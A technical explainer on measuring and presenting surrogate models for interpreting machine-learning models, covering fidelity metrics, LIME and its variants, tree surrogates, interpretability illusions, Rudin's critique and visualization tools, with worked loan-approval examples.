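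*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₑ* is 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.914, so kappa for the larger tree is (0.97 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.65. For the one-leaf tree, observed and chance agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is zero.

Burger borrows another correction from weather forecasting, where a skill score measures improvement over a simple reference forecast. If *D* is the average squared disagreement with the target model and *r* is the reference,

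skill = 1 − *D*(*S*) / *D*(*r*)

For labels coded as 0 and 1, squared disagreement is the share of mismatches. With the one-leaf tree as the reference, the larger tree's skill is 1 − 0.03/0.05 = 0.4, so it disagrees with the model 40% less often than the one-leaf tree does. Kappa is higher because it compares the larger tree with random choices, which agree with the model less often than constant refusal does.

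The 60% figure is much less certain than the 97% because it is based on only 50 approvals. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 46% to 74%. An analyst who can query the model freely can narrow this interval by finding more applicants whom the model approves, as long as the overall fidelity figure still weights approvals by their normal share of decisions.

### What to report with a fidelity figure

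A report should first state whether the test inputs are real records or made-up ones, and whom they represent. Overall disagreement is an average of the disagreement in each region of the inputs, weighted by the share of inputs that fall there. In the loan example, the larger tree disagrees with the model on 1.05% of refusals and 40% of approvals. The model refuses 95% of applicants, so overall disagreement is 0.95 × 1.05% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. Suppose another lender uses the same model and tree, with the same disagreement rates for refusals and approvals, but the model approves half of its applicants. Overall disagreement would then be 20.5%, and fidelity would fall from 97% to under 80%.

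The report also needs a trivial baseline, such as the one-leaf tree. For two models of similar accuracy, a suitable baseline is the agreement they would reach by chance. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses this baseline and notes that similar accuracy does not guarantee agreement on individual cases. On a yes/no task, two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of cases if their mistakes were independent (0.8² + 0.2²), so an observed agreement of 70% would be unimpressive.

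#### Results by class and region

Separate figures for each class would have exposed the problem with the one-leaf tree. It is also natural to report fidelity for each leaf of a decision tree, as State and colleagues do. They estimate the probability that the target model gives the same answer as the tree for inputs that reach that leaf. If the larger tree in the loan example has one "approve" leaf, that leaf's fidelity is 75%, since the model approves 30 of the 40 applicants who reach it. This figure should appear next to the rule for getting a loan, because the tree's overall fidelity of 97% is far too high for that rule. The differences can be just as large for surrogates fitted around a single input. Burger found an average skill of 0.74 across the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the input.

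Fidelity can also differ between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used data about income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. It found gaps of up to 7% between groups, and fidelity for disadvantaged groups up to 21% below the overall average. The 7% figure is an average over pairs of groups, so a single group can fall much further behind. Rebalancing the groups when fitting the surrogate reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them.

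Such gaps matter most when someone uses a surrogate to check whether a model is fair. Suppose a model approves 30% of men and 20% of women, while its surrogate approves 30% of men and 28% of women. If the surrogate's only errors are the extra 8% of women it approves, and there are equal numbers of men and women, its fidelity is 96%. Yet the approval gap shrinks from ten points to two, making the model look much fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate's approval gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors. These errors are signed, so mistaken approvals and refusals within a group can cancel out.

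#### Stability

Finally, the analyst should refit the tree on new samples and report how much it changes, because fidelity does not indicate this. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) grew 100 five-level trees from the same random forest, using new made-up inputs each time. On average, the trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs. Raising the limit on made-up inputs per node barely changed that agreement, but the trees' structure kept varying until the limit reached a million, when all 100 trees were identical.

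So many inputs are necessary because two candidate splits are often almost equally good. At each node, Zhou and colleagues' algorithm estimates the gap *Δ* in Gini impurity between the best split and each rival, and asks whether a new sample would reverse the order. To be confident that it wouldn't, the algorithm needs roughly

*n* > 2*z*²*σ*² / *Δ*²

inputs, where *z* is set by the tolerated risk of a reversal and *σ*² measures how much the estimated gap varies from input to input. Halving the gap between two splits therefore quadruples the number of inputs.

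Zhou and colleagues applied the method to an 88-question survey for diagnosing severe depression, with answers from 836 people. The resulting tree asks at most five questions and agrees with the forest 90% of the time. With up to 500,000 made-up inputs per split, the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. They note that instability matters less if a clinic uses the tree to screen patients than if people read it to learn about the forest, because a tree used for screening is the real reason for each result, even if its structure was partly due to chance.

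Their test keeps the forest fixed, so it doesn't show whether a forest trained on different patients would produce a different tree. A stable tree may also be consistently wrong. In the earlier example where salary and direct deposit always coincided, a program that breaks ties by taking the first column in the table could choose salary every time, even though the model uses direct deposit.

Yao and colleagues recommend much of this in a checklist for explanations fitted after training, which also covers computing limits and known failures. They advise analysts to flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. These details are still needed when a report uses a named metric. For example, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a "Surrogacy Efficacy Score" based on a tree trained to mimic a model. The entry describes the score as measuring both closeness to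 the model's predictions and reliability "relative to true outcomes", which confuses fidelity with accuracy. The OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists.

### High fidelity and poor predictions

A surrogate can match its target model well and still predict the real world badly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied this with linear surrogates, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. Eshbaugh's linearity score *λ* is the *R*² between a network *f* and the linear surrogate *g* that fits it best:

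*λ*(*f*) = 1 − E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / Var(*f*(*x*))

A score near 1 means a linear formula reproduces the network's outputs almost exactly. The score measures the linearity of the network, not of the data, since a network can learn a nearly linear function from nonlinear data.

Eshbaugh compared each network with its linear surrogate and with an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data. The simplest test used a wavy curve, *y* = *x* sin *x* plus noise. The network learned it well, with an *R*² of 0.98 against the true values, while both linear models scored about zero. The linearity score was also about zero, as expected for a network that has learned a curve with no overall slope.

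The result was more surprising on a dataset of medical insurance costs. The linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate matched the network closely. Against the true costs, the network had an *R*² of 0.87 and the ordinary linear model 0.78, but the surrogate had only 0.67. Someone who wanted a simple formula for predicting costs would have done better to fit a linear model directly to the data. Eshbaugh refers to several cases in which a high-fidelity surrogate did worse than a linear model trained on the data, but reports only this one.

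A third experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and also tested them on the poorest and richest tenths.

| Test districts | Linearity score | Network's RMSE | Surrogate's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

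The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle and richest districts. But it predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle districts and somewhat more accurately in the richest, where the network's errors were larger. Fidelity was therefore no guide to which model to trust for predictions.

The insurance surrogate may still be a good description of the network, since it was built to reproduce the network's outputs and captured 92% of their variation. But the remaining 8% can contain much of what makes a network more accurate than a simple model, so the surrogate may not show why the network predicts well.

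The surrogate falls short of the ordinary linear model for a different reason. When least squares fits both to the same inputs, the surrogate equals the ordinary linear model minus any linear pattern in the network's errors. If the network consistently underestimates costs for older patients, for instance, a faithful surrogate should too. The shortfall is oddly large, though. If the figures are accurate, a linear pattern makes up 0.11 of the 0.13 of variation that the network missed, and a trivial correction would make the network nearly perfect. Eshbaugh gives no margin of error for the insurance figures, and differences between the fitting and test samples may explain part of the shortfall.

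### New kinds of input

The California surrogate's fidelity fell sharply in the poorest districts, which were unlike anything in its training data. Trees have a similar weakness. If no applicant in the sample asked for more than $200,000, the tree has no split above that amount, so it treats a request for $2 million like one for $200,000, even if the model treats them differently.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied small language models. They simplified one part of a model and checked how often the simplified copy made the same predictions as the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

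Friedman and colleagues' first models learned to complete sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It uses an attention head, which compares a list of numbers for the current token with a list for each earlier token and draws most heavily on the best matches. The researchers compressed these lists from 32 dimensions to as few as four, keeping the directions in which the lists varied most across a sample of training sequences.

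The four-dimensional copy made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time when the arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The compressed lists seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's nesting level was odd or even, but lost some detail about the exact level. The coarse information was enough for the familiar sequences, which also tended to be shorter.

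A simplified copy can also do better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the attention head use only its single best match, the copy behaved like the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. The original got about 75% of those right, and the copy did slightly better. Anyone who studied only the copy would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

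Similar gaps appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The worst case was a head that helps copy words from earlier in the code. For repeated words that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified copy made the same prediction 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and standard keywords, which a model can often predict from the few characters just before them.

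Friedman and colleagues found no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, or in a separate test where the model had to use a familiar command in new combinations. They also used small models and simplified only one component at a time. Their results show that high fidelity on familiar inputs can fail to carry over to new ones, but not how often this will happen with a large model. An analyst who expects new kinds of input needs to test the surrogate on examples of them.

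Average fidelity can also be high when a surrogate reproduces the model's mistakes poorly. Researchers often try to explain a network by isolating a circuit, a small set of components thought to carry out a task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits on inputs that the full network gets wrong, and found that most preserve its correct behaviour much better than its mistakes. A surrogate tree can have the same fault, as in the earlier example of 100 borrowers, so anyone investigating a model's errors should measure fidelity on those errors separately.

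The usual test for a circuit replaces the activity of everything outside it and checks whether the output is preserved. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that this replacement changes the circuit's inputs, so its components may behave differently than in the intact network. When two circuits are the same size, the test can give a higher score to the one that reproduces the intact network's behaviour less well.

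Agreement between two language models can also be misleading. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when a model with public weights can stand in for a closed one. They compared 11 models on yes/no questions about short passages, measuring how strongly each model favoured "yes" and how much that changed when they deleted a sentence. For a typical pair, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's answers, but its reactions to deleted sentences accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's reactions. When they deleted single words instead, the 45% fell to 17%.

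As in the loan example, agreement on the easy part of the task inflated the overall figure, since part of the 72% came from both models getting the answers right. The figure for answers was 50% among questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 41% among those whose correct answer was "no". Both are close to the 43% for deleted sentences within the same groups.

### Rudin's case against surrogates

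Even a carefully measured surrogate disagrees with its target model on some inputs, and Rudin considers this a reason not to use surrogates for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, so the original would be unnecessary. Any explanation that couldn't replace the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a judge or doctor who can't tell which cases those are can't fully trust the explanation or the model.

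Exact conversions, such as the single tree that reproduces a random forest, are an exception to the claim that explanations must be wrong. But they fit Rudin's conclusion, because if the exact tree is small enough to read, there is no reason to keep the forest.

She proposes building a readable model from the start instead. With a surrogate, an organisation has two models to troubleshoot rather than one, and people can easily make mistakes when using a complicated model, even if its mathematics is sound. The COMPAS score uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

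Readable models can also become more accurate as people work with them. Rudin took part in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the results of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find faults in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

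Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She accepts that some high-stakes use might need a black box, but had not come across such a case.

A bank that has fitted a surrogate tree to the neural network it uses for loans can easily train another tree on its repayment records and compare how well all three models predict repayment. If either tree predicts as well as the network, the bank can use that tree instead, and fidelity to the network no longer matters.

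#### Targets that nobody can replace

The argument is weaker for people who cannot replace the model. A regulator, a journalist or a refused applicant may need to know what a lender's existing model does, and they can't learn that from a better model built by someone else. Replacing a model also doesn't explain the decisions it has already made. For tasks such as essay writing, there is no readable model to switch to.

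Outsiders may have to accept a partial account of a model, which can still be useful if they know how often it is wrong. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage had most influenced GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question 63%. On the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. An auditor could therefore use Qwen for the first kind of question and look for other evidence on the rest. Qwen's confidence in its answers did not help to identify the questions where it was reliable.

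Even this limited check requires access to the probabilities behind a model's answers. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their developers don't give users those probabilities.

A surrogate can also help researchers find patterns to check in the original model. The diabetes tree showed an odd result about unrelated diagnoses. Once researchers had confirmed that result in the forest, the tree's error rate no longer mattered for that finding.

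Anyone who can query the model can also partly answer Rudin's point about the unknown 10%, by running the model and the tree on a particular applicant and checking whether their answers match. This identifies cases where the tree gives the wrong answer, but not cases where it gives the right answer for the wrong reason, as in the direct-deposit example.

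## Explaining a single decision with a local surrogate

A refused loan applicant wants an explanation of one decision, and a surrogate for the lender's whole model may be wrong about that decision. A local surrogate imitates the model only for inputs close to the applicant's. Most curves look nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a simple formula can describe a model well near one input even when no simple formula describes the whole model.

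### How LIME works

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model that answers queries. To explain how a model classified a piece of text, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the text by deleting random words.
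2. It queries the target model on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight that depends on how close the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear surrogate, which adds up a number for each word still present, to the model's answers. Close copies count most in the fit.
5. It shows the user the words with their numbers. A positive number means that the word pushed the model towards its answer.

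LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels and greys out some of them. For a table of data, it draws new values for the features.

In symbols, the explanation is the surrogate *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *πₓ*) + *Ω*(*g*)

where

*L*(*f*, *g*, *πₓ*) = Σ *πₓ*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

*πₓ*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The input that needs explaining |
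| *f* | The target model, whose output is usually the probability of one class |
| *z* | An altered copy of *x* |
| *z′* | The same copy as a list of 1s and 0s, showing which words or patches remain |
| *g* | A candidate surrogate, here a linear model |
| *D*(*x*, *z*) | The distance between the input and the copy |
| *σ* | The width of the neighbourhood |
| *πₓ*(*z*) | The weight of the copy in the fit |
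| *L* | The surrogate's total error, with close copies counting most |
| *Ω*(*g*) | A penalty for complexity |

A copy at distance *σ* has 37% of the weight of an identical copy, and one at distance 2*σ* has 2%. Ribeiro and colleagues set *Ω* to zero for surrogates with at most *K* features and to infinity for all others, which limits every surrogate to *K* features. Finding the best *K* features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients of weak features to zero. It then fits the final coefficients by least squares.

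To check whether LIME finds the right features, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to decision trees and linear classifiers that used at most ten words to judge any product review. These models were simple enough that the researchers knew which words they used. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words.

LIME can also expose a bad model that looks accurate. One classifier in the same paper separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. On web pages about religion and atheism, its accuracy was only 57.3%.

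In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier that called an animal a wolf whenever the picture had snow in it. Of 27 graduate students who saw its answers, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, but a second look alone seems unlikely to account for such a large change.

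### How the width changes the answer

Suppose a lender's model tends to refuse both very small and very large loans, and approves a wider range of loans as income rises. With both amounts in units of $10,000, it approves an application when

income > 1.5 + (loan − 3)²

The model's boundary between approval and refusal is a U-shaped curve. The model approves a $20,000 loan for an applicant with an income of $30,000. To explain this decision, an analyst queries the model on 21 combinations of loan amount and income. A plus sign marks an approval, and the brackets mark the applicant.

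```
                 Loan
Income     1   2   3   4   5   6   7
   4       -   +   +   +   -   -   -
   3       -  [+]  +   +   -   -   -
   2       -   -   +   -   -   -   -
```

The analyst counts approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and fits a linear surrogate with LIME's weighting. Every loan size appears with every income, so the number for loan size is simply

*w* = Σ *π* × (loan − *m*) × *f* / Σ *π* × (loan − *m*)²

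where *m* is the weighted average loan. With *σ* = 1 this comes to 0.65/1.40 = 0.46, and with *σ* = 10 it comes to −5.87/74.73 = −0.08.

| Width *σ* | Number for loan size | Number for income | Weighted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.46 | +0.29 | 0.60 |
| 3 | +0.01 | +0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | −0.08 | +0.15 | 0.17 |

The narrow neighbourhood puts nearly all its weight on loans of $10,000 to $30,000, where approvals become more common as the loan grows. The wide one also puts heavy weight on loans of $50,000 to $70,000, all of which the model refuses. A larger loan therefore helps according to the first explanation and hurts according to the second, though each is a fair summary of its own neighbourhood. At *σ* = 3 the two effects almost cancel, so loan size appears not to matter.

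The same thing happens in LIME itself. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a feature's coefficient can fall to zero at certain widths. They had warned in an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), that a poor choice of width can make LIME miss a feature that matters to the prediction.

Choosing a very narrow width doesn't solve the problem. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) explained one prediction of a random forest that classifies wines, and got very different explanations at different widths. At *σ* = 0.1, every feature's number was zero, probably because LIME's software also penalises large numbers in the surrogate. When hardly any copies are close enough to count, the error term becomes tiny and the penalty determines the result.

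For tables with *n* features, the software's default width, *σ*, is ¾√*n*. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider this too wide to be local, and a short calculation supports them. By default, the software sorts each feature's values into four ranges and measures distance by how many features fall outside the input's range. Its weighting formula divides by 2*σ*² instead of *σ*², so a copy outside the input's range on every feature has a weight of exp(−*n* / (2 × 9*n*/16)), or 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy that matches on every feature.

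Garreau and von Luxburg also found that if the target model is linear, LIME's numbers are proportional to the model's own, and a feature the model ignores gets zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME should therefore avoid the mistake in the earlier direct-deposit example, because its copies vary salary and direct deposit separately. As with TREPAN, though, some copies describe people who could not exist. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the inputs into boxes, as decision trees do.

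#### Random samples

The loan example used every combination in the grid, but LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. A narrow neighbourhood makes this worse because a few copies get most of the weight. If the sample included no copies with a $10,000 loan, the number for loan size at *σ* = 1 would fall from 0.46 to 0.17.

Choosing a width therefore involves a trade-off. *OptiLIME* (2020) ran LIME repeatedly at different widths and found that as the neighbourhood widened, the explanations became more consistent from run to run but fitted the model less well. Drawing more copies reduces the noise at any width, but it requires more queries and doesn't resolve the differences between explanations produced at different widths.

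### Trees as local surrogates

LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, which makes the classes hard to compare. Sokol and Flach (2025), in *LIMETREE*, illustrate this with a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball. An image network assigned probabilities of 99.28% to tennis ball, 0.67% to golden retriever and 0.04% to Labrador. LIME returned three lists of numbers, which made it difficult to tell how the network distinguished the two breeds. A linear surrogate also can't represent the effect of a patch that matters only when another patch is missing, and it can predict probabilities below zero or above one.

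Sokol and Flach's method, LIMEtree, fits a single regression tree, which is a decision tree with numbers at its leaves. Each split tests whether a patch of the image is visible, and each leaf holds a probability for every class under study. Because one tree explains all the classes, its explanations of them cannot contradict each other. The tree also shows how changing the image would change the prediction. For example, covering three particular patches while leaving the ball visible switches the network's prediction to "golden retriever", with 54% probability.

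A small tree can still be wrong. A two-level tree for this photograph gives the two breeds almost equal probabilities when the ball is covered. But when Sokol and Flach covered only the ball and queried the network, it gave golden retriever a probability of 97%. The tree's figures are averages over many versions of the photograph with other patches covered too, so they poorly describe the version with only the ball covered.

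LIMEtree can match the model exactly on every altered copy under these conditions:

- The target model always gives the same output for the same input.
- Each list of 1s and 0s corresponds to exactly one altered input. This holds for deleted words and covered patches. It fails for tables, because an income "between $20,000 and $40,000" could be any of thousands of incomes.
- The tree is complete, with a leaf for every combination. With *d* words or patches, that takes 2*ᵈ* leaves and as many queries.

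The photograph has eight patches, so its complete tree has 256 leaves. This tree is a table of the network's outputs for 256 versions of one picture. It reproduces those outputs exactly but doesn't simplify them, and people need software to look things up in it. It also covers only versions made by blacking out these particular patches.

LIMEtree also has an option that takes less computation, for people who want only the rules in the tree. For each leaf, it finds the least altered copy that reaches the leaf and replaces the leaf's numbers with the model's actual output on that copy. Each rule then matches the model exactly on that copy but may be wrong for others that reach the same leaf.

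Sokol and Flach compared LIMEtree with LIME on three image datasets and two tabular datasets. Trees at two-thirds of their full depth had lower error than LIME. They describe this as two-thirds of LIME's complexity, which seems to understate the trees' complexity. For an image divided into eight patches, such a tree is about five levels deep and has up to 32 leaves, while LIME's explanation is a list of eight numbers.

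Eight people also tried both methods in a pilot study. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, yet all of them rated LIME easy to use and the tree difficult. Sokol and Flach suspect that people misread LIME's explanations and were overconfident. The study is far too small to confirm this, but it suggests that people are poor judges of how well they understand an explanation.

### More flexible surrogates

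#### Neural decision trees

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. The method fits an ordinary tree to the altered copies and rewrites it as a small neural network. It then softens the splits and adjusts the whole network to match the target model more closely. An ordinary split's output jumps from −1 to +1 at its threshold *t*, while a soft split outputs tanh(*γ*(*x* − *t*)), which rises smoothly between those values, more steeply for larger *γ*.

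They tested this on eight datasets, each time explaining a neural network with four hidden layers. The table shows the *R*² between the surrogate and the network. The last column is for GLIME, an earlier method that keeps the linear surrogate but draws its copies close to the input from the start.

| Dataset | Linear LIME | Ordinary tree | Neural tree | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
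| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The neural tree did best on six datasets, but plain linear LIME beat it comfortably on Ames housing, and GLIME's average is higher than the ordinary tree's. Better sampling can evidently help as much as a more complicated surrogate. The paper doesn't specify that the scores come from fresh copies, so they may overstate how well the more flexible surrogates do.

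In a further experiment, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos added hidden layers to the target network one at a time. With three or more layers, the linear surrogate's *R*² often fell below 0.2. The performance of ordinary trees levelled off or declined after two or three layers, while neural trees stayed accurate. In the main results, however, the network had four hidden layers and the linear surrogate never scored below 0.24. Deeper networks are probably harder to imitate locally, but how much harder seems to depend on the data.

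The neural tree is also harder to read because its splits are soft. An input partly follows every path, and the prediction blends all the leaves. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a user can still trace a path from root to leaf, but that path may account for a small part of the prediction. Their experiments set *γ* to 1. On a feature scaled from 0 to 1, an input 0.1 above the threshold then gets an output of only 0.10 before tuning, so the split barely separates it from an input at the threshold.

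Explanations also varied more between runs than linear LIME's did. On handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for linear LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation raises the chance of finding a more faithful explanation, but that doesn't much help someone who runs the method once and can't tell whether the result is faithful.

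#### Bent lines

HF-LIME, by Shrestha and colleagues, uses a surrogate made of straight pieces joined at bends. It builds the surrogate from hinge functions such as max(0, income − 3), which is zero up to an income of 3 and then rises. HF-LIME also draws its copies from a ball around the input instead of from the whole range of the data.

The tests covered five datasets, three kinds of target model and six neighbourhood widths. On average, the new method's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same sampling with an ordinary linear surrogate, and its error was already 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the gain appears to come from sampling. The test points were drawn from the same kind of ball around the input that both newer methods sample from. This favours them over LIME, although a local explanation should be accurate near the input.

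HF-LIME's surrogate is supposed to be about as readable as a linear one, but Shrestha and colleagues did not test this with readers. There is a specific reason for doubt. To get a single number for each feature, HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the hinges that involve it. Suppose the surrogate contains

2 × max(0, income − 3) − 2 × max(0, 3 − income)

This is a straight line with a slope of 2, so income matters equally everywhere. Yet the two coefficients add up to zero, so a reader who saw only their total would conclude that income had no effect. Someone using HF-LIME should therefore look at the shape of the fitted line instead of the total. This is manageable for one or two features but gets difficult when hinges for different features are multiplied together.

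### Judging a local explanation

The simplest way to check whether an explanation is stable is to run the method several times with new random samples. Fixing the random seed gives the same explanation every time, but only because it repeats the same sampling error. If a feature's weight changes sign between runs, the analyst should use more samples or report that the direction of the feature's effect is uncertain.

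Consistent explanations can still be inaccurate. On the California housing dataset, linear LIME's explanations had a similarity of 0.999 across runs but an *R*² of only 0.30. An explanation should come with its error, measured on new samples near the input. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind.

The report should also state the neighbourhood's width, how the software measured distance, and how it made the copies. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that no effective method exists for finding the best width, and that changing the width can easily reverse an explanation. An analyst can at least try a range of widths and report which conclusions hold across all of them. In the loan example, income counts in favour of approval at all three widths, while the effect of loan size depends on the width. Publishing results for the whole range also makes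 it harder for a lender to pick the width that gives the most convenient answer.

A local explanation may not hold for the whole model, since a feature that matters near one input may matter little elsewhere. To give a broader view, Ribeiro and colleagues developed a procedure that selects a few inputs whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. People who saw these explanations were better at choosing the more reliable of two classifiers than people who saw explanations of randomly chosen inputs. Even well-chosen inputs can miss places where the model behaves differently. The narrow explanation for the applicant who asked for $20,000 correctly shows that larger loans do better, but someone with the same income who raised a request from $40,000 to $50,000 would go from approval to refusal.

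## Drawing a model's decision process

People often explain a model with a picture of how it reaches its answers. The target model is usually too large to draw, so the picture shows a surrogate or replacement model. A good picture therefore also shows where that model disagrees with the target.

### Rules and trees on screen

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) presents a display for people such as doctors and bankers, who have to work with a model but may know little about machine learning. The surrogate is an ordered list of if-then rules, fitted to the target model's outputs on made-up inputs. Each rule applies only to inputs that no earlier rule has matched.

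A long list of written rules is hard to search, because each rule mentions different features in a different order. RuleMatrix gives every rule a row and every feature a column. The lender's tree from earlier would look roughly like this (the fidelity figures are invented):

```
         Missed     Loan ($1,000s)     Income ($1,000s)
         payment    0   10  20  30     0   25  50  75     Answer    Fidelity
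Rule 1   yes            ########                          refuse       98
Rule 2   yes        ####                                  approve      71
Rule 3   no                                ########       approve      95
Rule 4   no                            ####               refuse       96
```

In the real display, each filled cell also contains a small histogram of that feature, with the accepted range shaded. A band representing all the data runs down the left of the rows, and a branch leaves it at each rule. The branch's width shows how many records the rule catches, so a thin branch means the rule rests on little evidence.

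The display shows the surrogate's errors separately from the target model's. The ring around each rule's fidelity score is green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80% and red below 50%. Next to it, coloured boxes show the target model's predictions, with stripes marking the wrong ones. The "approve" rule in the earlier loan example, with a fidelity of 75%, would get a yellow ring. The rule that used salary instead of direct deposit would get a green ring, even though it gave the wrong reason.

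Ming and colleagues used the display on a neural network that predicts diabetes. The rules helped them find a group of 62 patients for whom the network was right only 56% of the time, compared with 79% across the training data. When they retrained the network with extra weight on such patients, average test accuracy rose from 72.4% to 75.5%. That is about six more correct predictions in a test set of 192, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

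Nine people also tried the display and got 120 of 126 answers right. Most of the questions tested whether they could read the drawing, for example by finding the rule with the most data behind it. Most participants were computer science students, and the study included no doctors or bankers.

*Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) followed this up with a display that shows a surrogate tree next to a table of its rules. Each node is a pie chart whose size shows how many records reach it and whose slices show their labels. Wider branches carry more records. Users can click a node to collapse everything below it, or move a slider to cut the tree back to a chosen fidelity. A bar shows how much fidelity the smaller tree has lost.

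For a neural network trained on credit-risk data, a tree with 101 nodes had a fidelity of 94.2%, and 100% fidelity required 325 nodes. Di Castro and Bertini don't mention a separate test set, so these figures may be too high.

Their display also scores each feature by how much its splits reduce Gini impurity, as a percentage of the total reduction. This score has the same weakness as a feature's position in the tree. In the earlier example of one loan model and two samples of applicants, income would score 67% and group 33% in the first sample, and the reverse in the second.

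Rows and branches both become unmanageable as the surrogate grows. Ming and colleagues had evidence that people could read their display only for lists of fewer than 60 rules and 20 features. *RuleExplorer* (2024), a later matrix display for models made of many trees, first shows a few representative rules and lets the user zoom in on the rest. It also marks rules that differ sharply from the others, which a short summary might hide.

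### Trust and the depth of a tree

In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) tested how the depth of a surrogate tree affects the people who use it. Their participants, 57 psychology undergraduates at Cardiff University, learned to tell wines from two regions apart using seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity, after hearing that an AI could do this almost perfectly. One group had no tree, and the other three each had a tree of depth one, two or three that approximated the AI.

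The students first classified 60 wines with feedback after each answer, then another 60 without feedback. Those with a tree kept it on screen for both rounds and then did a third round without it. They also rated their understanding of the AI and their trust in it on a nine-point scale.

Students with a tree were much more accurate than those without one, but accuracy was very similar at all three depths. The deepest tree took about three times as long to use as the shallowest, but students with deeper trees gave higher ratings for both understanding and trust.

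The students' accuracy fell when they no longer had the tree. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trees had still helped them learn, but they don't statistically compare this last round with the group without a tree. By then the tree groups had also practised on 60 more wines.

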